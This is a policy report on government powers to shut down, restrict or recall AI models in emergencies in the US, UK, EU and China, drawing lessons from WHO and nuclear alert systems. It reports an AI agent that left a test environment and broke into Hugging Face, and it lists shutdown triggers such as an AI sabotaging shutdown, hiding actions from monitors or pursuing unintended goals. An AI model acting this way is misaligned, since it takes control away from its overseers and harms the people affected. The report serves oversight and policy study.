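The Defense Production Act, a Korean War statute, gives the president broad authority to direct private industry for national defence. In *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models*, Bullock, Van Arsdale and colleagues (2024) rank it among the most promising existing powers over AI, though they expect robust oversight to need new legislation. President Biden used the Act to make AI companies report on their training runs and safety tests, under an order that the government has since rescinded. According to Lawfare, Congress designed the Act's core powers for steel mills and tank factories, and how far they reach depends on what the government demands. An order to supply something is close to their original purpose, unlike an order to stop an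 activity. The Act was due to expire in September 2026 unless Congress extended it again.

The US federal government has had a National Cyber Incident Response Plan since 2016. The plan makes the Justice Department responsible for investigation, the cyber agency CISA for helping victims, and the Director of National Intelligence for intelligence. Under a 2021 law, the Secretary of Homeland Security can also declare a "significant incident", which releases money from a response fund. The Secretary must first find that such an incident has happened or is imminent and that ordinary resources will probably fall short. Neither the plan nor the declaration lets anyone order a company to switch off a model. An AI failure might not qualify, because the law covers events that endanger computer systems "without lawful authority", and a bank, for example, may have authorised an AI agent to change its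 payment system. In 2024, Wasil and colleagues called for a clearer division of responsibilities between agencies and noted that the government's National Preparedness Report left out AI risks.

The US government used trade law to take two AI models offline. On the afternoon of Friday 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. The company couldn't reliably tell which of its users were foreign, so within hours it disabled both models for everyone. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the government's letter gave no details of the security concern, but the company understood that someone had found a "jailbreak", a way around Fable's safeguards.

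Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, called the legal basis plausible but the facts murky. Export rules let the Commerce Department impose a licence requirement on a company by letter, immediately and without public consultation. The rules clearly cover model weights, but a customer who types a question into Fable never receives the weights. The Harvard Law Review essay, which appeared after Bloomberg had published the letter, is more sceptical. The letter relied on a rule about military intelligence users in a few countries, such as Russia and China, yet it applied to every foreigner. The department had also treated cloud computing as a service outside the export rules. A legal technology company sued on 23 June, and the department lifted the controls before the end of the month, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill*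 (2026).

The US government can stop an American company's model within hours, at least if the company chooses to comply before contesting the order. But the power it used depends on the model reaching foreigners, and would be poorly suited to a case where an agent was harming only Americans.

### American proposals that are not yet law

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would create a shutdown power designed for AI. It is a bill, numbered H.R. 9917, which Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced on 23 July. The Secretary of Homeland Security, acting through the director of CISA, would give the order after consulting the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence. The Secretary would first have to determine that one of these "covered incidents" had occurred outside structured testing:

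- An AI system sabotaged or interfered with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
- Its unintended conduct killed at least 10 people or caused at least $100 million in economic damage.
- It hid a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
- It pursued a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, for example by disobeying instructions in a setting involving critical infrastructure.

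The order would have to be proportionate. It could suspend particular accounts, end all users' access, stop the model from running or shut the system down completely. The company would have to preserve the model's weights and activity records, warn users as far as practicable, and confirm that it had complied, which CISA would check. The company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, and the order would stay in force meanwhile. If the Secretary did not answer within five days, the request would fail. The company could also challenge the order in the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days. A company that defied an order would face penalties of up to $20 million a day.

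These answers are much clearer than those in current law, but the bill's legal test is strict for an emergency. The Secretary must determine that an incident *has occurred*, and during the first hours officials may only suspect one. The bill mentions a lower standard, "credible risk", in a passage about the graduated controls that Homeland Security should consider requiring companies to build, but it doesn't apply that standard to the emergency order itself.

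The bill would also leave out many companies. It covers systems whose development used more than $100 million worth of computing power, and only if the company offers the system to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes that the bill might not cover an incident OpenAI admitted to two days before Lieu and Moran introduced it, in which OpenAI's agent broke into Hugging Face. The break-in began inside a test and involved a model OpenAI had not released, so OpenAI could argue that the bill didn't apply. The government could reply that the bill defines testing as taking place in a controlled environment, and that the agent had left one.

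In late November the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu, whom House Democrats had just elected to their fourth-highest post, wanted Congress to pass it before the session ended.

California may act sooner. On 18 November, Governor Gavin Newsom released recommendations that would let the state order an immediate shutdown in an emergency and would require companies to have verified protocols for carrying one out. Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) lists other proposed powers, including a cap on AI systems that design their own successors. The legislature would have to turn the recommendations into law. Newsom leaves office in January, but his successor, Xavier Becerra, has promised to move quickly on legislation, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing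 as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026). Whether the shutdown power is usable and safe to grant will depend on which official would give the order and what evidence that official would need, and the governor's summary specifies neither.

Congress could also limit what California does. As introduced, the FRONTIER Act, another bipartisan House bill, would stop states from imposing new obligations on AI developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. Those areas cover much of Newsom's plan, though not the shutdown power. Broadband Breakfast reports that on 19 November Lori Trahan, one of the bill's sponsors, published an outline that would let states keep stricter rules, but that the text of the bill had not changed.

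### The United Kingdom

British law has no separate step for declaring an emergency. Instead, ministers make emergency regulations under the Civil Contingencies Act 2004, with a statement that describes the emergency and confirms that the legal conditions are met. The Act's list of harms fits an AI failure well, as it includes disruption to communications, transport, health services and "a supply of money". A long card outage might count as the last of these.

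Emergency regulations can do almost anything an Act of Parliament can, so in principle a minister could order a company to disconnect a model, or order a data centre to stop hosting it. Ministers can use the regulations only if existing law might be too slow or ineffective, and the regulations must be proportionate. They lapse unless both Houses of Parliament approve them within seven days, and courts can strike them down.

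Yet the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a London think tank, concluded in September 2025 that the government "does not have the necessary powers to intervene in a crisis" involving AI. Since the statute is so sweeping, this seems to be a claim about practice. The government did not use these regulations even for COVID-19. To use them against an AI company, officials would have to decide what to order, draft it and defend it in court, with no earlier example to follow. Tommy Shaffer Shane, who wrote the think tank's report, makes a similar point in TIME's *Preparing for an AI Emergency*. He warns against relying on laws that are 20 or 50 years old, and fears that ministers who need action within hours will pull levers and find them "not really attached to anything".

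The report makes 34 proposals. Nathan Gevao of the law firm Burges Salmon, in *Preparing for AI Emergencies*, sets out the main ones:

- Ministers could compel AI companies to hand over information, direct what the companies do and restrict access to their models during a crisis.
- Companies would have to report serious incidents to the government.
- Leading AI companies would take part in regular tests of the country's readiness.
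- The government would publish a national AI security strategy, like the one it has for biological threats.

Shaffer Shane offers these powers partly as an alternative to regulating models before release. He assumes that Britain will end up with more dangerous models in wider use than it would like, because strict rules could slow its growth and lose it American goodwill, and he asks how to prepare for that. The plan's weakness is that the largest AI developers are American. A British minister could probably make a company block its British users, since the company has staff and revenue in Britain that it could lose. Making it shut down a model in an American data centre would be much harder, and the US government might object.

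The think tank hoped the government's planned AI bill, which was already late, would include its proposals. Gevao notes that the government had not announced the bill's scope, contents or consultation date at that time. More than a year later, there is still no such law. For now, British officials would have to rely on the 2004 Act, the powers of regulators such as those for banks, and companies' goodwill.

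### The European Union

The EU can coordinate the response to a crisis and can restrict an AI model, but different people exercise these powers under separate rules. Each member state still decides whether to declare an emergency in the ordinary sense, because the EU treaties leave national security to the member states.

In June 2025, the Council of the EU, where national governments meet, adopted a non-binding blueprint for cyber crises that describes who works with whom as an incident grows. National technical teams share what they find, then the heads of national cyber crisis authorities coordinate through a network called EU-CyCLONe, and the most serious cases go to ministers and ambassadors. Under EU law, an incident is "large-scale" if it exceeds one country's capacity to respond or has a significant impact on at least two. The payments scenario would meet that definition if at least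 two of the three countries were EU members, and nobody would have to prove that AI was involved.

At the political level, the Council uses its Integrated Political Crisis Response arrangements. The country holding the Council's rotating presidency activates them after consulting the affected governments. They have two active modes, one for sharing information and one for preparing joint decisions. The presidency used the second for COVID-19 and after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Activation lets officials meet and work from the same briefing, but gives them no new power over a company.

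Under the AI Act, the European Commission has had enforcement powers over general-purpose AI models since August 2026. Through its AI Office, the Commission can demand documents, test a model itself, and require the developer to reduce a serious risk. Where "necessary and appropriate", it can also require the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The Act calls these measures requests, but a developer that ignores one can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The developer can challenge the decision at the EU Court of Justice.

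This is the strongest explicit power over AI models in force in any of the four jurisdictions. But it works like product regulation, through information requests, evaluations and a possible "structured dialogue" with the company, and the Act has no special procedure for acting within hours. The AI Office also has no formal role in activating the Council's crisis arrangements, so an informed official would have to connect the two by telephone.

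### China

China has gone furthest in naming AI in its emergency plans. Its National Emergency Response Plan of February 2025 puts "artificial intelligence security" incidents on the same monitoring list as earthquakes and infectious diseases (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026, *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*). Two months later, President Xi Jinping told the Politburo, the Communist Party's leadership, that China should have early warning and emergency response systems for AI.

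China's Emergency Response Law assigns responsibility by severity, with local governments handling smaller events and the State Council leading on the most serious. Officials can therefore give orders without a formal state of emergency, which the constitution reserves for extreme cases. The Cybersecurity Law lets them restrict network communications in a particular area during a major public security incident, if the State Council approves. The 2023 rules for generative AI also let regulators suspend a service that breaks them. The Emergency Response Law requires measures to be proportionate. A company can ask a higher authority to reconsider an order, and can sue in some cases, but courts can't review the declaration of a state of emergency.

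In September 2025, the Chinese national standards committee TC260 issued an emergency response guide for generative AI. It sorts incidents into ten categories and four levels of severity, and describes what a provider should do before, during and after one. For example, it recommends automated monitoring of model inputs and outputs. The guide is not binding and is addressed to companies that run AI services. It covers steps that American and European plans mostly leave to each developer.

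Zhang and colleagues caution that China's rules mostly target harmful content and ordinary security failures, and that preparation for catastrophes remains underdeveloped. Still, if the supplier in the payments scenario were Chinese, Beijing would probably have the least trouble making it stop, but the company would have few ways to contest a mistaken order.

### What officials can order

The least disruptive order requires a company to hand over information. In the first hours, officials need the agent's activity logs, a list of the customers it serves, and the name of someone who can disconnect it. Such an order does little harm if the alarm is false, so the legal threshold for issuing it can be low. The order should also forbid the company from deleting any data, since investigators may need it later.

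An order to restrict access can block one account, one kind of task, one country or everybody. How narrow it can be depends on what the company has built in advance, a lesson the law firm Chamberlain Hrdlicka draws from the June order. Anthropic did not collect its users' nationality, partly to protect their privacy, so it could not cut off only the people the government had named. A supplier of payment software would be better placed because it knows which banks are its customers.

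Throttling, or slowing a service, keeps it available while reducing how much an agent can do per minute. In the earlier example, a fault starts in 100 shops and doubles every ten minutes, reaching 6,400 within an hour. If throttling halves its speed, it reaches only 800 in that time, which gives engineers longer to find the cause. But throttling does little against an agent that can cause serious damage with one action, such as deleting a database. It also slows legitimate users, some of whom may be working on the repair.

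Switching infrastructure to manual control removes an AI model's access to the equipment without changing the model itself. After hackers cut power to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine in December 2015, crews restored it within hours by driving to the substations and closing the breakers by hand. This worked because the switches still worked manually and the staff knew how to use them. An operator that no longer has manual controls, or staff who understand them, can't follow an order to change to manual control. Card payments have almost no manual mode, though some terminals can store transactions for later and shops can take cash if customers have any.

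A government could also order a data centre to stop hosting a model. This may be the only option if the developer refuses to act or can't be found. But a data centre usually rents its computers to many customers and may not know which of them is running the model. Switching off the whole building could also cut off access to a hospital's records, and a model that runs in several countries would keep running elsewhere.

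### Why nobody can recall an open-weight model

All these orders depend on somebody controlling the model. Users of a hosted model such as Fable 5 send their requests to computers run by the developer or a partner cloud company, so the developer can cut off access. With an open-weight model, the developer publishes the weights, and anyone can download them and run the model on their own machines without further contact with the developer. The developer usually has no list of who has a copy and no way to disable one.

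A government could still order the developer and the main download sites to remove the file. That would reduce the number of new copies, but each existing copy is complete and its owner can pass it on. Users also modify these models, so a search for the exact original file would miss many versions. Anyone with the weights can also train away the model's safeguards, so safeguards can't substitute for recall.

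Officials have more influence over the hardware. The largest open models need expensive chips that most people rent, so a government could ask cloud companies to stop running a particular model for their customers. It would have to persuade other governments to do the same, and this wouldn't stop smaller models that run on a single computer. Stolen weights are hard to control for the same reasons, so Wasil and colleagues include protecting weights in emergency preparedness. Once the weights are out, responders have to concentrate on protecting whatever the model could attack, for instance by fixing the software flaws it exploits.

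The American bill has this limit. Officials must consider how a company makes its weights available when they decide which companies the bill covers, but the shutdown capability it requires can work only on systems that the company or its partners still run.

### The case against broad powers

A government could use the power to switch off AI models to punish a company. Critics of the June order had reasons to suspect this had happened. Anthropic was already fighting the Pentagon in court over a decision to blacklist the company. After the order, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the earlier decision to remove Anthropic from the Pentagon. According to Rozenshtein, the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar hacking abilities.

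The administration's account was different. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, wrote that a trusted partner of both sides had shown that the jailbreak could help make a cyberweapon work, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied that the technique had revealed only minor, previously known flaws, which other public models could also find. Outsiders could not tell who was right, because the government had published neither its evidence nor a standard to judge it against. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* criticises a process that took place "entirely behind closed doors". Only ten days earlier, President Trump had ordered agencies to set up a voluntary system for reviewing models before release.

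Governments also tend to put emergency powers to new uses. Grabow (2026), in *The Defense Production Act*, argues that presidents of both parties have turned a law for mobilising industry in wartime into a general tool for subsidising favoured industries. Grabow writes for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that opposes most such intervention, but the Act's use in AI policy is consistent with the argument. One administration used it for AI reporting, and the next threatened to use it in a dispute over AI safeguards. A government with the power to shut down AI agents that have escaped control could likewise start using it on models whose answers it dislikes.

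Even an honest official could make a damaging mistake. Anthropic said hundreds of millions of people had access to the model. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* warned businesses that the model might be running inside sales platforms, coding tools and automated agents, some of which adopt the newest model automatically. Companies would have to find each connection and either disable it or send its requests to another model.

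The June shutdown was a fairly mild test of this danger. ABC News' *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026) reports that Fable 5 had been widely available for less than a week, so few customers can have depended on it yet. Anthropic's older models also kept working. If a government shut down a model that hospitals and banks had used for two years, along with its older versions, the order itself might cause an emergency.

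Supporters of shutdown powers answer with procedural safeguards. Anthropic itself accepts that governments should be able to block unsafe models, through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has called for third-party assessments and protection against political favouritism. The AI Kill Switch Act provides for a written legal test, proportionate measures, notice to users, a report to Congress and access to a court. It also requires officials writing the rules to consider the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure and the option of moving users to a backup or earlier version of the model.

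These safeguards would have improved the June order a good deal. The government would have had to identify a covered incident, and a newly discovered jailbreak that had harmed nobody would probably not have qualified. But the bill protects the AI company better than the people who depend on the company. Only the company can ask the Secretary to reconsider, and the bill does not compensate businesses that lose money because of a mistaken order. It also sets no expiry date for orders.

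Independent assessment is harder to do quickly. Anthropic's outside testers, for example, spent weeks on Fable before its release. The solution is probably to require less evidence for narrow, easily reversed measures. An official could freeze logs or suspend one customer's agent on reasonable suspicion, but would need stronger evidence and a second agency's agreement to shut a model down for everyone. These powers could still be abused, although an official who wanted to punish a company would have less scope to do so.

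### The payments scenario: 20 minutes after the alarm

Suppose the supplier in the invented example is American, and card payments have failed in the United States, the United Kingdom and one EU country. The duty officer's lawyers look for a legal power to make the supplier switch off its agent.

They find no power that works within the hour. The American bill isn't law, and a 30% suspicion would not meet its test anyway. An export control letter could make the supplier cut off its foreign customers, but that would leave the agent running in American banks. British ministers could make emergency regulations if the outage threatened serious damage, but the agent runs on computers in the United States. The European Commission could ask for documents from the company whose model the agent uses.

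The banks can also lock the agent out by cancelling the passwords and keys that let it into their systems. Bank supervisors have strong influence over banks and can press for this precaution without an emergency declaration or proof that AI is the cause. The options are therefore to lock the agent out of the banks or to persuade the supplier to switch it off for every customer.

In the earlier estimates, a full alarm with a complete switch-off had an expected gain of 250 million. The supplier now reveals that its other customers include hospitals, which use the agent to schedule operations. Suppose switching it off for them would cost another 350 million, whether or not the emergency is real. The full alarm would then have an expected loss of 100 million. Suppose also that locking the agent out of only the banks would cost 10 million if the alarm is false and bring a net benefit of 800 million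 if it is real. The expected gain from this lockout would be 0.30 × 800 million minus 0.70 × 10 million, or 233 million.

The three central banks tell their countries' banks to lock the agent out. The supplier agrees to keep its logs and to slow the agent down for everyone else. Payments stay down because the banks still have to undo the agent's changes. The supplier says it also has customers in eleven other countries and asks whether anyone has warned them.

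## How health and nuclear agencies raise an international alarm

Most proposals for AI emergencies borrow from two existing systems that countries use to warn each other about health and nuclear emergencies. The International Health Regulations allow the head of the World Health Organization to declare an international emergency. Under the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident, a government warns other countries directly or through the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), without anyone declaring an emergency.

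### From a suspicious event to a declaration

Governments wrote the current health regulations in 2005, two years after the SARS outbreak, and last amended them in 2024. The regulations cover any event that could spread disease internationally, including one whose cause nobody knows yet. Each country must keep an office that WHO can reach at any hour.

When a country's health officials find something worrying, they answer four questions from Annex 2 of the regulations:

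1. Is the public health impact of the event serious?
2. Is the event unusual or unexpected?
3. Is there a significant risk of international spread?
4. Is there a significant risk of international restrictions on travel or trade?

If the answer to any two of these questions is yes, the country must notify WHO within 24 hours. A few diseases, such as smallpox and SARS, require notification whatever the answers. The regulations give officials 48 hours to assess an urgent report, and the 24 hours start when they finish, so three days can pass between the first report to the capital and the notification to WHO. If officials know too little to answer the questions, they should consult WHO anyway.

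WHO can also act on reports from other sources, such as the press or another government. It asks the country concerned to verify them, and the country must reply within 24 hours. WHO normally keeps a country's own notification from other governments until WHO has declared an emergency or confirmed international spread, which reduces the harm a country risks by reporting. But if a country turns down WHO's help and the danger is great enough, WHO should tell other governments what it knows.

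WHO's Director-General decides whether to declare an emergency, after consulting the affected country and seeking advice from an Emergency Committee. The committee is made up of outside experts chosen for the event from a standing roster, and at least one should be nominated by the affected country. That country can argue its case before the committee but can't postpone the meeting. If the country and the Director-General still disagree after 48 hours, the process goes ahead without the country's consent.

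### What a declaration obliges states to do

A declaration obliges states to do very little. The Director-General issues temporary recommendations, which the regulations define as "non-binding advice". They expire after three months unless the Director-General extends them. A country may go further than WHO recommends if it has scientific grounds, but it must explain its reasons to WHO if, for instance, it holds up travellers or goods for more than 24 hours. WHO can ask the country to reconsider but can't punish it. The firmest duties in the regulations concern information, and they apply whether or not anyone has declared an emergency.

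A declaration tells each government what WHO expects of it. WHO's *First meeting of the IHR Emergency Committee regarding the epidemic of Ebola* (2026) sorts countries into three groups by risk. It recommends that the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Uganda screen departing travellers and set up emergency operation centres, that their neighbours investigate any suspected case within 24 hours, and that all other countries prepare for arriving travellers who might be ill. It does not recommend suspending flights or refusing entry.

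Since September 2025 the regulations have had a higher level, the "pandemic emergency". It applies to a communicable disease that is spreading widely within several countries, exceeding the capacity of their health systems and causing substantial social or economic disruption. The disease must also require rapid international action involving whole governments and societies. A high risk is enough to meet each of the first three conditions, so the Director-General doesn't have to wait for hospitals to fill up. Truby's definition of an AI emergency would be easier to apply early if it also covered events that were only at high risk of exceeding a country's capacity.

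Eleven countries rejected the amendments that created this level: Argentina, Austria, Brazil, Canada, the Czech Republic, Germany, Israel, Italy, the Netherlands, the Philippines and the United States. Seven of them needed their parliaments' approval first and planned to withdraw their rejections once they had it. The other four, Argentina, Israel, Italy and the United States, seem to have objected mainly to interference with their sovereignty. HHS's *The United States Rejects Amendments to International Health Regulations* (2025) announced the American decision on 18 July. Since the US government rejected a new alert level that comes with non-binding advice, it may also reject one for AI, where most of the leading companies are American.

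Member states also rejected a proposal for an "early action alert", a lower level for events that need WHO's advice but are not yet emergencies. The Director-General still has no formal alert below an emergency, like an official in the payments scenario who could only raise a full alarm or wait.

### Ebola, COVID-19 and mpox

The committee and the Director-General have handled uncertainty quite differently from one outbreak to the next.

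| Outbreak | Committee's position | Declaration | Cases reported by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ebola, West Africa | Unanimously in favour, 6–7 August 2014 | 8 August 2014 | About 1,700 |
| COVID-19 | Divided, 22–23 January 2020; in favour, 30 January | 30 January 2020 | About 7,800 |
| Mpox | 11 to 3 against, 23 June 2022; 9 to 6 against, 21 July | 23 July 2022 | More than 16,000 |
| Ebola, Congo and Uganda | In favour, 19 May 2026, after the declaration | 17 May 2026 | 10 confirmed, 246 suspected |

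Guinea reported its Ebola outbreak in March 2014. WHO declared an international emergency four and a half months later, by which time 932 people had died. Margaret Chan, then Director-General, did not convene the committee until August, so the committee did not cause the delay. Emails later obtained by the Associated Press show that senior WHO staff had discussed a declaration in June but worried that it would anger the affected countries and damage their economies. The epidemic eventually killed more than 11,000 people. An independent panel criticised WHO's delay and suggested an intermediate level of alert, which member states later rejected.

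WHO learned of a cluster of pneumonia cases in Wuhan, later identified as COVID-19, on 31 December 2019. WHO's emergency committee first met on 22 and 23 January and split roughly in half, and the Director-General, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, did not declare an emergency. A week later, the committee met again and agreed that the outbreak qualified as an emergency. China's confirmed cases had risen from 557 to 7,711 in that week. An independent panel later concluded that Tedros should have declared an emergency after the first meeting.

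The same panel called February 2020 a lost month because most governments did little after the declaration. Many acted only after 11 March, when Tedros described the outbreak as a pandemic, a word that had no legal meaning in the regulations at the time. An earlier declaration would therefore have given governments an extra week, but it isn't clear that they would have used it.

In 2022 Tedros became the first Director-General to declare an emergency without the committee's support, in response to mpox. Most of the committee had opposed a declaration that June, and he followed its advice. A month later, with cases up more than fivefold, he asked again. Reuters' *WHO’s Tedros acted as tie-breaker to break disagreement over Monkeypox designation* (2022) reports that nine members were against and six in favour. Their opposition was understandable, since only five people had died and WHO still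 rated the global risk as moderate, but Tedros declared an emergency.

WHO officials denied that Tedros had overruled anyone. According to a transcript from WHO (2022), Mike Ryan, who ran its emergencies programme, argued that the committee hadn't reached a consensus, so there was no advice to go against. Tedros explained that members don't formally vote, because a vote would turn their advice into a decision. These accounts seem a little generous, given that a clear majority was against him. But he was acting within his powers, and his reason, that the outbreak was spreading quickly in ways scientists didn't understand, would apply to many AI incidents.

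In May 2026 Tedros went further and declared the Ebola emergency before any committee had met. WHO's *Epidemic of Ebola Disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026) acknowledges "significant uncertainties" about how many people had caught the virus and how far it had spread, and treats them as part of the reason to act. Eight of the first 13 samples had tested positive, which suggested a much larger outbreak than the reported one. The committee met two days after the declaration and agreed with it (WHO, 2026).

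Declaring the emergency quickly did not contain the disease. Xinhua's *WHO updates Ebola response recommendations, urging better security and faster research* (2026) puts the toll in Congo at more than 12,000 cases and 5,900 deaths by 24 November. The virus had been circulating for some time before anyone detected it, no approved vaccine existed, and WHO's *Ebola disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026) names rising insecurity as the greatest obstacle to expanding the response. The epidemic might have been worse without the early declaration, but an alarm has limited effect if responders have no treatment to offer and can't safely reach patients.

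### The nuclear alarm

The international system for nuclear alerts grew out of the Soviet government's failure to warn other countries after a reactor exploded at Chernobyl on 26 April 1986. Two days later, radiation alarms went off at the Forsmark power plant in Sweden, more than 1,000 kilometres away. Swedish engineers found that the radiation wasn't coming from their plant. Sweden then questioned the Soviet government, which admitted the accident that evening.

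Governments adopted the Early Notification Convention five months later. It covers an accident at a reactor or other civil nuclear facility that releases radioactive material, or is likely to, if the material could cross a border and affect safety in another country. The government must then take these steps:

1. It notifies the countries that are or may be affected "forthwith", either directly or through the IAEA, and also notifies the IAEA itself. The notice gives the nature of the accident, the time and the exact location.
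2. It promptly sends whatever else would help other countries limit the harm, such as weather conditions, radiation measurements and protective measures. This includes the "assumed or established cause", so a government can't hold back its best guess until an inquiry has finished.
3. It updates this information as the situation develops and answers questions from affected countries.

The IAEA passes the notice on to other governments. Its Incident and Emergency Centre in Vienna, which opened in 2005, takes calls day and night, checks reports with the country concerned and runs a secure website where governments post what they know. It can also arrange help if a country asks. Since 2011 it has also been responsible for assessing how an accident may develop. But the IAEA has no power to declare an emergency, and each government decides for itself whether to evacuate people or restrict food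 imports.

The convention has no penalty for failing to report an accident, and some governments have stayed silent. In the autumn of 2017, monitoring stations across Europe detected a cloud of ruthenium-106, a radioactive metal. No country reported an accident. Scientists compared the readings with wind patterns and traced the cloud to the southern Urals, where Russia has a large nuclear reprocessing plant. Russia denied that the plant was responsible. Because other countries had their own measurements, they could still warn one another and establish that the levels in Europe were harmless.

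### How Fukushima's rating fell behind the accident

The International Nuclear Event Scale, which dates from 1990, is separate from the duty to notify. Level 0 is for events that don't matter for safety, levels 1 to 3 are incidents, and levels 4 to 7 are accidents. Each level is roughly ten times as severe as the one below it. The country where the event happened chooses the rating.

On 11 March 2011, an earthquake and tsunami cut the power that cooled the reactors at Japan's Fukushima Daiichi plant. Japan's nuclear safety agency provisionally rated the accident 3 on a scale that goes up to 7, then raised the rating to 4 on 12 March, after an explosion at one reactor. The agency raised it to 5 on 18 March and to 7 on 12 April, 32 days after the accident began. Most of the radioactive material had already escaped in March.

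The rating lagged because the upper levels depend largely on how much radioactive material has escaped. Level 7 starts at the equivalent of several tens of thousands of terabecquerels of radioactive iodine. The agency eventually estimated a release of 370,000 terabecquerels, but this took weeks, partly because the disaster had knocked out instruments around the plant. The head of France's nuclear safety authority had already put the accident at level 6 on 15 March, when Japan's official rating was still 4.

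The Japanese government didn't wait for the rating. It declared a nuclear emergency on the first evening and ordered people within 3 kilometres to leave, then widened the zone to 20 kilometres by the following evening. On 16 March the United States advised its citizens to stay at least 80 kilometres away. The late rating did more damage to public understanding than to the emergency response. When the agency raised the rating from 5 to 7 in April, many people abroad thought conditions at the plant were getting worse, although releases had fallen considerably since March.

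An AI severity scale could easily repeat this mistake. If it counted only confirmed losses, officials would have to grade the payments failure low in the first hours and raise the grade in steps as banks reported their losses. Officials should therefore base the grade on the harm they expect, mark it "provisional" and show the time they issued it. No urgent measure should depend on the grade reaching a particular number. It would also help if someone other than the developer's home government could publish a second opinion, as the French regulator did.

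### Which parts would work for AI

The most attractive feature of the health system is that one designated person decides whether to declare an emergency. The Director-General declared one over mpox on 23 July 2022, when a body that needed consensus would not have acted. But he held back in January 2020 when his committee was divided, so having a single decider helps only if that person is willing to act without much backing. The nuclear system works without a single decider because governments mostly need facts from each other and can act on those facts separately. Countries could first set up an AI warning system on the nuclear model while they debate proposals for who should declare an emergency.

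An outside advisory committee is also useful, but it would have to meet after the alarm, because even WHO's fastest committee took two days to meet. For an AI incident, it makes more sense to follow the order Tedros used in May 2026, in which the decider acts on the early evidence and the committee then advises whether to continue. Finding independent members could be difficult. At the July 2022 mpox meeting, WHO's ethics officer asked every member and adviser present about conflicts of interest and found none, according to WHO's report. But many of the people who best understand advanced AI models work for the companies that make them or own shares in those companies. Somebody would have to recruit and vet the experts well before a crisis.

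The duty to notify other countries of an AI emergency should follow the nuclear wording, which requires notice "forthwith". The health system allows up to 48 hours for assessment and then 24 hours to notify, which would be too slow for an AI failure that spreads in minutes. An AI notification system would also need a step in which companies report to governments, because a government usually can't notify anyone until a company has informed it.

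A harder problem is that countries that report promptly often suffer for it. South Africa reported the Omicron variant of COVID-19 on 24 November 2021, and within days dozens of countries had restricted travel from southern Africa. WHO asks governments not to respond like this but can't stop them. Similarly, if a government reported a dangerous fault in one of its companies' models, other countries might block that company's products. A promise of confidentiality during the first hours, similar to WHO's, would remove some of the fear of reporting, and so would an agreement to start with narrow measures such as suspending one agent's access.

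Both systems allow an alert before anyone has proved the cause. WHO published its first notice about the Wuhan outbreak on 5 January 2020 under the heading "pneumonia of unknown cause". None of the four questions in Annex 2 is about the cause, and Truby's definition of an AI emergency doesn't require proof of it.

But the health test works partly because doctors can recognise a disease without knowing which one it is. An AI test that left out the cause would cover every large computer failure. The CrowdStrike outage of 2024 was serious, unusual and international, so it would have passed, although AI was not involved. An AI alarm should probably also require a credible reason to suspect an AI system. The standard should be low. For example, it would be enough that an AI agent made the last change before the failure.

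### Evidence that outsiders can't measure

AI differs most from the two older fields in who holds the evidence. Sweden detected radiation from Chernobyl with equipment at one of its own power plants. Disease is harder to observe from abroad, and in January 2020 WHO depended heavily on what China told it. But after scientists published the virus's genetic sequence on 11 January, laboratories anywhere could develop a test for it. Two days later, Thailand confirmed the first case outside China, using a sample from a traveller. Radiation drifts across borders and patients travel, so other countries eventually obtain evidence that the first government doesn't control.

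The best evidence about an AI model, such as activity logs, internal test results and the weights of a closed model, is on its developer's computers or those of the developer's cloud provider. After the Hugging Face break-in, the public learned whose agent was responsible only when OpenAI came forward. No neighbouring country has an instrument that would have detected this sooner.

This difference is one of degree. Banks can see what an agent did inside their own systems, and their records may be enough to justify locking it out. Anyone can test an open-weight model. If several victims compared their records, they might well find a common supplier before the supplier admitted anything. That is a good reason to let affected countries, and not only the developer's home country, raise the alarm. But the victims would still struggle to learn why the agent acted as it did, whether it had copied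 itself elsewhere, or what it might do next.

Governments may also want to keep the evidence secret. The agent might belong to a military or an intelligence service, or it might have used a software flaw that the government hoped to exploit itself. Publishing the details could also show attackers how to repeat the incident. The nuclear convention addressed this concern by making it optional to report accidents involving nuclear weapons. The major powers probably wouldn't sign an AI agreement without a similar exemption, which would leave some of the most dangerous incidents uncovered.

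Secrecy would be less of an obstacle if an agreement let governments warn others without giving a full explanation. A government could tell others which service to disconnect and what damage to look for without revealing how the model worked or who had been using it. The nuclear convention already lets governments send information in confidence. Recipients would have to act partly on trust, since they couldn't check the warning with a Geiger counter or a laboratory test. They would be more likely to trust a government whose earlier warnings had been accurate.

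### The payments scenario: 40 minutes after the alarm

In the invented example, the supplier has asked whether anyone has warned the eleven other countries where it has customers, and nobody has. The duty officer at the central bank that raised the alarm tries the four health questions, replacing "public health impact" with "impact". The failure is serious and unusual, and it has already crossed borders. Other countries might also restrict the supplier's services. The officer has at least three yes answers, and two would be enough.

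The officer then writes a message with the same kinds of information as a nuclear notice. In it, the officer gives the time of the failure, the three countries affected and the supplier's name, and identifies the supplier's AI agent as the suspected cause. The officer estimates a 30% chance of a real emergency, reports that banks have locked the agent out as a precaution, and asks each country to check whether its own banks use it.

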